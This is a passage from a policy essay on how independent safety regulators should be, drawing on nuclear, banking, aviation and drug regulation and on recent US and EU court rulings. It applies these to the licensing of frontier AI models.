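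Independence might have made more difference in Japan. The US NRC, which then had some insulation from the president, had since 1988 required reactors to be able to survive a temporary loss of all their normal power. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, knew about a similar danger and did nothing. But this compares only two countries, which also differed in their courts, electricity companies and experience of accidents. Japan's utilities also influenced their regulators directly, and job security does little to stop that.

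The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that insulating regulators from politicians is not enough. The bank's supervisors had found its problems and could give it orders without a politician's approval, but they still acted too slowly. They also worked largely in secret, as supervisors usually do. The FAA was much less insulated but kept its estimate just as private. Outside experts could not point out the error before the disaster in either case, and Tucker's argument for independent agencies depends on experts being able to do so.

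### What disasters can and cannot show

Inquiries follow disasters, so they give a distorted picture of regulators. Suppose a country has 50 safety agencies, ten of them independent, and all are equally likely to have a disaster. About 80% of the inquiries will concern agencies that aren't independent. A reader of those inquiries could easily conclude that independence prevents disasters, even though it makes no difference in this example. Most real safety regulators lack strong insulation, so it isn't surprising that three of these four lacked it.

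Investigators also look for warnings after they know the outcome. Similar banks had about ten open findings each, and most of them survived, so the failed bank's thirty-one are weaker evidence against its supervisors than they seem. To judge the supervisors, an investigator would need to know how often they had seen equally serious problems at banks that didn't fail.

A comparison within Japan avoids some of this distortion. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. NISA had left so much of the decision to the companies that Onagawa's safety depended on its owner's caution.

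Researchers could instead compare many regulators, whether or not they had suffered a disaster. Bank supervision provides the most usable data, because banks report bad loans every year. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, scored two decades of reforms in more than 40 countries and found that reforms giving supervisors more independence were associated with fewer bad loans. This is some evidence for independence, but governments that make supervisors independent may improve the rules at the same time, and a bad loan is very different from a banking crisis.

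Major nuclear accidents are too rare for this kind of study. Suppose independent regulators halve the risk, from one major accident in 5,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000. After 10,000 reactor-years under each type of regulator, researchers should expect two accidents without independence and one with it. But about four times in ten, the independent regulators would have at least as many accidents as the others by chance. A study could therefore find no benefit even if independence saved many lives.

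### Aviation's long-run record

Accidents in aviation have been common enough to show a trend. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of nearly 40, and the most recent period includes both MAX crashes. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, criticises the FAA's oversight of Boeing but acknowledges the agency's historically excellent safety record.

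Regulators deserve only part of the credit for aviation's safety record. Engines also became more reliable, and airlines lose customers when their planes crash. But the FAA and its foreign counterparts contributed by requiring equipment such as collision warnings, and they were less insulated from politics than a central bank is. An agency under political control can therefore oversee a very safe industry, even when manufacturers do part of the agency's work.

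Part of the explanation is that aviation separates accident investigation from regulation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, including criticism of the FAA, but cannot write the rules. Each crash therefore gives the regulator new information and the public a way to check how the regulator uses it.

A regulator of reactors or dangerous pathogens can't rely on learning from disasters, but investigators could still examine near misses and failed tests. Boeing had such a warning in a 2012 simulator session, six years before the first crash. An independent investigator with a right to see the results could have made them public.

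## Do safety regulators become too cautious, and who corrects them?

The inquiries into Fukushima, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX examined whether regulators had been too lax. Governments rarely hold inquiries into whether regulators were too strict, though officials who get most of the blame for disasters and little credit for benefits are likely to refuse too much. Drug regulation is a good test of this prediction, because approving a harmful drug and refusing a useful one can both kill patients, and researchers can estimate the harm from each mistake.

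### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, or by rejecting one that does. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market group, argues that the FDA, the US drug regulator, has more reason to fear the first mistake, because newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug but not the people in the "invisible graveyard", who died for lack of a good one.

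Drug trials conventionally use a threshold of 2.5%, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. They usually include enough patients to give an effective drug an 80% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these figures came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm.

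Their paper calculates the threshold that would minimise the total expected harm to patients. It measures the harm of rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease:

severity = (*D* + *YLD*) / (*D* + *N*)

Here *D* is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, *N* is the number of people living with it, and *YLD* is the years they live with disability, weighted by its severity. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment in general, which Montazerhodjat and Lo use as the harm of approving a useless drug. So for pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

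| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | The usual 2.5% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | Too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | Too strict |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | Too strict |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | Too lax |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | Too lax |

The final version of the study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

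To see why the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is so high, suppose companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 effective ones. With the conventional trial, regulators approve 25 of the useless drugs and reject 200 of the effective ones. If each wrongful rejection counts ten times as much as a wrongful approval, the total harm is 25 + 2,000 = 2,025. With the best trial, regulators approve 279 useless drugs but reject only about 12 effective ones, so the total harm is about 400.

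In the 2015 paper, the conventional threshold was too strict for 20 of 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. Most of the errors are in the direction FEE predicts, but fear of blame should make officials too strict about mild diseases as well. A simpler explanation is that any single threshold will be too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for milder ones. The results also don't support less testing. A conventional trial with an 85% chance of detecting an effective drug needs 1,150 patients in each group, and for every disease except pancreatic cancer, the best trial is larger.

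The exact thresholds depend on rough assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half the drugs in trials work. If 60% did, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2%, and if 40% did, it would be below 20% by their formulas. They also assume that useless drugs do the same harm whatever the disease, though some cancer drugs are far more toxic than the average medicine.

Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could estimate how bad each mistake is, while FDA officials would still decide on each drug. Patients would then help set the goal that guides those decisions.

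### Approvals that the FDA later withdrew

The FDA has been willing to take more risk with drugs for serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, it can approve a drug on indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, and require the company to confirm the benefit later. It introduced this in 1992, after dying AIDS patients had organised and protested, making the victims of delay visible.

Some of these drugs turned out not to help. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it slowed the growth of tumours. Later trials didn't show that patients lived longer, and the FDA withdrew its approval for that use in 2011. In 2011 the FDA also approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023.

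These cases show that the FDA isn't always too cautious, but the approvals may still have been reasonable when officials made them, because a regulator that tries to save more patients with deadly diseases will also approve more drugs that don't work. Approving early works well only if the regulator quickly withdraws the drugs that fail, and Makena kept its approval for about four years after the trial that found no benefit. A regulator might not get the chance to correct a mistake that leads to a reactor accident or an engineered epidemic.

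### Deaths from Japan's reactor shutdown

All of Japan's reactors eventually shut down after the Fukushima accident, and most stayed shut for years. Utilities replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. Because the price rise came from the accident and not from a change in demand, the study could use it to estimate how electricity prices affect deaths.

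The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and projected deaths from radiation at 130 in its summary of the study, for a total of 1,362. If the study's estimates hold for the whole country, higher electricity prices probably killed more people than that within four years. So in terms of deaths alone, the shutdown was worthwhile only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima at least once every four years.

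The main weakness of this comparison is that it uses deaths from an accident that had already happened, which the shutdown couldn't prevent. The deaths in cold weather should instead be compared with those another accident might have caused. If that accident could have been 100 times as deadly, preventing one every 400 years would have been enough to offset them. The comparison also assumes that the estimates hold in places the researchers didn't study. The abstract of the 2021 version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports the deaths in cold weather but no longer compares them with deaths from the accident. However, the estimate doesn't include deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuels caused.

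The new regulator caused only part of the delay, since local opposition and lawsuits also kept reactors shut. And the government could have prevented some of the deaths by helping people pay for heating. Still, the study supports the prediction about unseen victims, because nobody could tell which deaths in a cold winter were due to the price of electricity, whereas the reason people had left Fukushima was well known.

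### Did regulation stop Americans building reactors?

Critics of the NRC point to the reactors that companies never built. In his executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump said that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but that only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. He added that the NRC charges applicants by the hour and so collects more when its reviews are slow.

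These numbers don't show how much of the decline was due to safety rules. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive. In 2012 the NRC licensed four reactors of the same design, two in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The Georgia reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. The owners of the South Carolina reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Slow licensing can't explain the problems that arose after all four reactors were licensed.

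Regulators can also add costs during construction, for instance by demanding a design change in a half-built plant. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 8% interest, each year of delay costs it $400 million, whether an inspector or a supplier's mistake causes the delay. To measure the cost of regulation, researchers would have to trace each delay to its cause, which the order doesn't attempt. The order directs the NRC to set strict limits on when it can demand design changes after construction has begun, but this would reduce only the delays that regulators cause.

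### Congress changes the mission

Congress changed the NRC's mission before Trump returned to office. The ADVANCE Act, which the president signed on 9 July 2024 according to the NRC, had support from large majorities in both parties. The act requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. In a July 2026 notice, the NRC includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society" in its purpose.

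The Act partly reverses the 1974 reform, which separated regulating nuclear power from promoting it. The NRC still has to ensure "adequate protection", but it must also consider the benefits society loses when the agency refuses or delays a reactor. Congress didn't say how much extra risk, if any, the NRC should accept for those benefits. The Act's "unnecessarily" is as vague as "adequate", so whoever controls the NRC has a lot of freedom to interpret both.

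### The president's order

The 2025 order interpreted them in favour of building. It set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and required the NRC to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The NRC had to propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within 18 months, by 23 November 2026.

The order also requires the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on keeping an existing one running within a year. Under earlier laws, the NRC set target dates and reported to Congress when it missed them. The new deadlines are binding, and the NRC can extend them only if the applicant is at fault. Otherwise, a review must now end by a set date even if engineers still have questions. Officials could then refuse the licence, but they would be doing so under a president who wants many more reactors.

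In June 2025, three weeks after the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The law allowed commissioners to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he was fired without cause. The later ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it doubtful that such protections can be enforced. Trump then chose a new chairman, Ho Nieh, a former NRC inspector who had joined the commission in December 2025.

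The White House reviews the commission's draft rules before the public comments on them. It reviews them again afterwards, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors. As of 1 September 2026, one final rule had been with the White House for 358 days.

### The dispute over radiation

The order also required the NRC to reconsider two radiation standards. One, the linear no-threshold model, estimates risk by assuming that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small the dose. The other is a rule about how much risk to accept, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limit.

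The order called both the linear model and ALARA flawed. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC's July 2026 proposal keeps the linear model because the evidence doesn't support declaring any dose completely safe. But the proposal drops ALARA. So the commission kept its scientific judgement despite pressure from the president but gave way on the trade-off.

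Nieh compares ALARA to telling drivers to stay below 55 miles an hour and also to go as slowly as reasonable. Drivers wouldn't know whether that meant 50 or 25, and he says reactor designers have the same problem. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) also quotes Edwin Lyman of the watchdog group Union of Concerned Scientists, who says removing ALARA takes away companies' incentive to keep protecting workers and the public as well as they do now.

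The NRC says it isn't lowering its standards, because the main dose limits will stay at 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. But those limits allow much more risk than people usually face, partly because ALARA keeps doses well below them. Radiation agencies commonly assume about a 1 in 2,000 chance of fatal cancer per rem. Each year's exposure at the limit would therefore give a worker about a 1 in 400 chance of fatal cancer, and a member of the public about a 1 in 20,000 chance. The public's risk would be 25 times the cancer risk in the NRC's 1986 safety goals.

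Removing ALARA makes the rules easier for outsiders to monitor, as Tucker would want. But the NRC could have lowered the limits when it dropped ALARA, which would have made the rules clearer without allowing more risk. Leaving the limits where they are is a choice about values, even if the NRC presents the removal of ALARA as a clarification.

### The new rules in late 2026

The NRC had finished several of the new rules by late November 2026.

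| Subject | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for new types of reactor | Designers get more freedom in how they show that a reactor is safe | Final in March 2026 |
| Reactors tested by the Energy or Defense Department | Companies can reuse the test data | Final in October 2026 |
| Hearings on disputed licences | Time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months | Applies from 3 December 2026 |
| Expert advisory committee | Reviews only what the law requires, unless the commission asks for more | Due on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |
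| Radiation | Drops ALARA | Proposed in July 2026 and could take effect in early 2027 |

The first of these was partly Congress's idea. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) notes that an earlier law had required a new licensing framework, and that the NRC finished it about 21 months ahead of the deadline.

The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the hearings will also start earlier, without waiting for the NRC's staff to complete their technical review. Neighbours who object to a reactor may therefore have to argue their case before seeing the staff's full findings. But objections to the proposed rule did change it. According to the National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026), the NRC dropped plans to restrict representation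 by non-lawyers and to make objectors argue the substance of a complaint before it had agreed to hear it.

The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the advisory committee, which drafted the first reactor safety goals in 1980, will no longer regularly review the NRC's safety research and will lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Nieh says the committee can now concentrate on new and important safety issues. The change also leaves the NRC with less criticism from outside experts, and Tucker considers such criticism essential to keeping an agency honest.

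### Did politicians reset the trade-off or weaken the regulator?

There is a strong case that elected politicians should decide how safe a reactor must be. Congress had never voted on that question, so the NRC's caution reflected the values of its officials as much as those of voters. If those officials gave too little weight to cheap or reliable power, only elected politicians had the democratic authority to overrule them. Congress did so with support from both parties, and Trump signed his order after winning an election.

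NRC reviews have also become faster. POWER lists the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and the renewal of an existing reactor's licence in under 12 months. These results don't show whether the NRC still catches as many faults.

Elections won't provide a good check against loosening safety reviews too far. Suppose a country has 100 reactors and faster reviews double the risk of a major accident at each, from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 5,000. The chance of getting through a four-year presidential term without a major accident falls only from 96% to 92%. The extra risk will probably go unnoticed until someone else is in office, so relying on elections brings back the short-sightedness that independence was supposed to prevent.

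The NRC has also lost some of its ability to judge the risk. Bradley Crowell, another commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. A change in how much the public values electricity would not justify estimating the danger less accurately.

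The commission has refused to abandon the linear model, which shows that it has so far continued to use its own scientific judgement. But a president who can dismiss commissioners over their values can do the same over their estimates of risk. After Hanson's removal, a commissioner who thinks a design is too dangerous has to consider whether they will be dismissed for saying so.

### Changing the law or changing the officials

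An agency with a fixed mandate can't keep up with changes in public support for a technology unless politicians can correct it. If they do so by statute, as Tucker wants, they have to debate the new aim and vote for it, the courts can hold the agency to the wording, and future commissioners inherit it. Congress can change the agency's aim this way without making any official afraid to report a risk.

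Directing or dismissing officials is faster, and Mashaw would defend it because voters can hold the president responsible. But a later president can reverse the policy in the same way. A company might design a reactor with thinner shielding because the NRC has dropped ALARA, but the reactor may run for 60 years, and new commissioners could restore ALARA long before it closes. A standard in statute, even a slightly stricter one, would better protect the company from such a reversal.

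Congress's vote for the ADVANCE Act shows that political support for nuclear power had grown, but it didn't settle how much risk people living near reactors would accept. Congress also left the trade-off vague, which gave the president room to set it. Legislators have started to put parts of his order into law. By November 2026, a bill to make the limits on the advisory committee permanent had passed the House and was awaiting a Senate vote.

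## What does the law allow legislators to hand over?

Congress told the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" without "unnecessarily" limiting nuclear power, and left the commission to work out how much risk that allows. American courts have tolerated such vague mandates for most of the past century, but since June 2026 they have not let Congress protect the heads of most regulators from dismissal by the president. In the European Union, by contrast, legislators can shield regulators from ministers, and sometimes have, but the courts limit how much political discretion legislators can give them.

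### How vague can a mandate be?

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under a test that dates from 1928, Congress can still let an agency write binding rules if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935.

The best-known challenge to a safety limit is the Benzene case of 1980. Benzene, a chemical in petrol, can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its statute required it to set the limit that would best ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no worker's health suffered. OSHA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could meet. It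 did not estimate how many cancers the change would prevent.

The Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. For example, they said that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a one in 1,000 chance that regularly breathing petrol fumes would be fatal might well be. They left OSHA to choose a point between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million. They also required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, a burden of proof that Congress had not clearly set.

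Four judges had given a risk of 1 in 1,000 as an illustration, and OSHA went on to use it, over a working life of 45 years, as its benchmark for a significant risk, without a vote in Congress. That is about 1 in 45,000 a year. HSE's limit for British workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 45 times higher, but it is the most risk that workers should bear, while OSHA's figure is the level at which regulation can begin.

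Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the statute was invalid. He thought Congress had to decide whether some workers should die because saving them would cost too much, and that it had avoided this choice by writing "feasible", a word that legislators on both sides could interpret as they liked. Tucker makes the same complaint about vague mandates. But no other justice joined Rehnquist's opinion, and a year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court read "feasible" as "achievable". On that reading, Congress had already made the choice by putting workers' health above any cost that an industry could survive.

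The Court went further in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001). A lower court had objected that the EPA had no principle for deciding how much air pollution was too much, and had invited the agency to supply one. The justices unanimously upheld the statute, including its requirement of an "adequate margin of safety", and said Congress didn't have to specify how much was too much. They also said an agency can't make an invalid statute valid by limiting its own discretion. Publishing a maximum acceptable risk would make an AI regulator's decisions more predictable, but it wouldn't make the delegation lawful if Congress had delegated too much.

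Congress doesn't have to set a numerical limit, even when it easily could. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers argued that Congress should have capped the charges that pay for subsidised phone and internet services. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because the statute allowed the FCC to raise only what was "sufficient" for purposes that Congress had described. A statute that told an agency to keep the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic "adequately low" would probably survive too.

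Two other doctrines limit what an agency can do with a vague statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authority from Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would struggle to justify a licensing system for frontier AI under its power to forbid "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A new statute that plainly required licences would solve the problem. Congress would have to say that the agency could set the limit, but wouldn't have to set it itself.

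*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide what the statute means and, if Congress has given the agency discretion, where that discretion ends. Suppose a statute prohibits the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of mass death". A court would decide whether deaths abroad count, while the agency would probably decide whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is unreasonable. If legislators don't say whose deaths count, judges may make that value choice for them.

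### The end of job protection

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. The law let him remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had upheld the same law in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive. Landis, who defended delegation to expert agencies, was delighted with the ruling.

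On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can't enforce every law alone. He argued that officials who help are using the president's power, so the president must be free to dismiss them, which also lets voters know whom to blame. In Roberts's view, an agency uses executive power when it writes rules that bind private parties, judges cases against them or takes them to court. A regulator that licensed AI models would do at least some of this.

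Roberts also doubted that insulating officials from the president keeps them out of politics, arguing that they often become more subservient to Congress. Tucker gives much the same reason for not calling the SEC fully independent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution has no general rule about removing officials. Congress had protected the members of regulatory commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. She agreed that accountability to the president was valuable but thought stability and impartiality were too, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance them. Presidents could already influence the FTC by choosing its chair, shaping its budget and dismissing commissioners who neglected the job.

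She also argued that the other safeguards depend on job protection. Congress can require a commission to include members of both parties, but a president can now dismiss everyone from the other party. A seven-year term means little if the president can end it on any day. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two of its five commissioners left.

She expected the NRC, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, among others, to lose their independence. The majority ruled only on the FTC, but the Supreme Court had already hinted at its view of the product safety commission. The Court's interim order in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) suspended a ruling that had let dismissed members of that commission keep working, because the commission used executive power much as the federal labour board did. By then the president had also removed an NRC commissioner. The Congressional Research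 Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect the members of any commission that uses executive power from removal without cause.

There may be an exception for bodies that only investigate. Roberts contrasted the power to sue people with the power to gather information, which earlier justices had seen as helping Congress write laws. The Chemical Safety Board studies accidents and recommends changes, but can't order a company to make them. On this reasoning, Congress might still be able to protect a panel of scientists who estimated an AI model's risk and let someone else decide whether to release it. Nobody can rely on this yet, since the majority declined to define the limits of executive power, and Sotomayor put the Chemical Safety Board on her list.

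### More power for the president

The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* took no powers away from the agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, worried in a separate opinion that the president would now control those powers. Congress had given commissions broad power to make rules and judge cases, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. Landis had noticed that broad powers and independence tended to go together.

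Congress would find it hard to take back the powers it delegates. It can delegate a power with a simple majority and the president's signature, but a president who wants to keep the power can veto a bill that takes it back. Overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both houses, so recovering the power to set a reactor limit might take 67 votes in the 100-member Senate, even if 51 were enough to delegate it.

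Gorsuch wants the Court to apply the intelligible-principle test, or something stricter, much more seriously. The Court could then strike down vague safety mandates such as "adequate protection". No other justice joined his opinion, and only three dissented in *Consumers' Research*, so he doesn't yet have the votes. But Mashaw defends vague mandates on the ground that voters can elect a president who will interpret them differently, and that defence now applies to nearly every American regulator. Anyone who finds it unconvincing for catastrophic risk has more reason to want Congress to write the limit.

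### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled on the president's attempt in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, *Trump v. Cook* (2026) kept her in office while she challenged her dismissal, because the president hadn't given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond. The justices didn't decide whether he had good cause to dismiss her, but they said that cause required a "substantial threshold", since otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext.

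They also ruled that the governors' job protection was constitutional, which the government had not disputed. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, relied on history and saw the Federal Reserve as the heir to two early national banks. The first Congress chartered one in 1791, and its directors answered to private shareholders. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of its successor, founded in 1816.

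The founders' reasons were much like the modern case for independence. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, wanted the bank's directors to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and feared that the mere suspicion of political control would destroy its credit. He was describing a commitment problem nearly two centuries before Kydland and Prescott. Safety regulators can claim the same reason for independence but not the same history, since Congress didn't order steamboat inspections until 1838, half a century after the founding.

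The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests the Court may look for similar precedents from the founding era when it considers other agencies. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should benefit from the founders' insight that some decisions need protection from politics. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, thought the two rulings were in "serious tension".

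The Court's reasons for letting the governors keep their job protection concerned money, but the governors also supervise banks. So the official who oversees a failing bank can have legal protection that the official who oversees a reactor probably can't. It's hard to see a functional reason for this difference, since both need to resist pressure to be lenient.

### Can a private body do the job?

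Congress can't avoid the ruling in *Slaughter* by giving the final decision to an industry body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set binding hours and wages for the whole industry. Congress tried again with industry boards that proposed coal prices and a government commission that could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in 1940. Private bodies may help write binding rules, but a public authority must make the final decision.

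Self-regulatory organisations have to fit this pattern. These are private industry bodies that write and enforce binding rules under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, needs the SEC's approval for its rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, since a firm that has already closed gains little from winning later.

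Horse racing shows how much government supervision of a private regulator is enough. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and doping rules for the sport. The FTC could check whether the rules were consistent with the statute, but had no power to change them over policy disagreements. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022. Weeks later Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023.

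Some people want an industry-funded regulator for AI. It could lawfully design tests and draft thresholds, as long as a government agency could reject them. But the president can dismiss the head of almost any such agency, so the private body would be only as independent as the president allowed.

### Europe's limits on discretion

The European rule comes from a court case about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a fund that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, which a court could review against objective criteria. It couldn't delegate wide discretion, because the bodies would then be making economic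 policy in place of the institution that the treaty held responsible.

Lawyers applied the Meroni doctrine to EU agencies as well as private bodies, which discouraged legislators from giving agencies much power of their own. For example, the European Medicines Agency's scientists evaluate new medicines, but the Commission formally approves them.

The Court loosened the doctrine in 2014. After the financial crisis, EU legislators had given the European Securities and Markets Authority the power to ban, in an emergency, short selling, which is betting that a share's price will fall. Britain objected that the agency had too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the statute set conditions on its use. The agency could act only if national regulators hadn't dealt adequately with a threat to financial markets or stability. It also had to consult other bodies, and a ban would lapse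 after three months unless the agency renewed it.

Legislators could therefore probably give an EU agency the power to block an AI model that fails a specified test. The power to decide how many deaths faster economic growth is worth would be much harder to defend legally, because that looks like the kind of policy choice the Court wouldn't allow the High Authority to delegate in 1958.

The EU treaties set a related rule for delegation to the Commission itself. Legislators can let it fill in or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the EU Court explained that legislators must make the political choices themselves. Rehnquist wanted a similar rule for workplace safety. Nobody knows how strictly the EU Court would apply its rule to a limit on catastrophic risk, but a law that left the acceptable chance of mass death entirely to the Commission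 would invite a challenge.

The Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 within its own administration. The AI Act gives the main powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which exercises them through the office. Because no power passes to a separate agency, the Meroni doctrine is not an obstacle. The office has no legal protection from the commissioners above it, who are also trying to promote a European AI industry. Its position is a little like that of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. The commissioners themselves are partly insulated, since national governments may not instruct them and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote.

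EU law has no equivalent of the ruling in *Slaughter*. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany for letting its government make rules on energy networks that EU law had reserved for an independent regulator. Germany argued that such important decisions needed democratic legitimacy. The Court replied that EU legislation already gave the regulator detailed criteria, so the regulator did not have broad political discretion. The ruling is close to Tucker's position because it allows a regulator to be independent of ministers if legislators have first made the political choices.

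### What legislators can still do

| Arrangement | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature writes a maximum risk and an agency applies it | Allowed | Allowed |
| The legislature asks for "adequate" safety and an agency chooses the maximum | Allowed, but the president can control the choice | Doubtful |
| Officials with job protection decide on releases | Probably not allowed outside the Federal Reserve | Allowed if the law limits their discretion |
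| Scientists with job protection estimate the risk and others decide | Possibly allowed, but untested | Allowed |
| An industry body writes the binding rules | Allowed only if an agency can reject them | Allowed only for narrow, reviewable tasks |

American states have more freedom than the first column suggests, because *Slaughter* is about the part of the Constitution that covers the federal executive. A state could create an AI commission whose members have job protection if its own constitution allowed it and Congress hadn't reserved the subject for itself.

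Congress can also still make a commission harder for the president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree. Suppose a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to act. At least one member from outside that party must then agree to every decision. If the president dismisses both of the other members, the remaining three can't act.

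The effect depends on what happens when the commission cannot act. If developers need its approval before releasing a model, dismissals would stop every release, and the president would have a reason to keep the opponents in office. If developers can release models unless the commission objects, dismissals would allow every release. So a rule that protects the public under a licensing law could leave it unprotected under a law that relies on objections.

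A numerical limit in the statute gives firmer protection. A president who can replace every commissioner still can't lawfully change a limit of 1 in 10,000 that Congress has enacted. But the new commissioners could still produce a low estimate of the risk, so it matters a great deal whether Congress can protect the scientists, a question that remains untested.

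## Who decides today whether a frontier AI model may be released?

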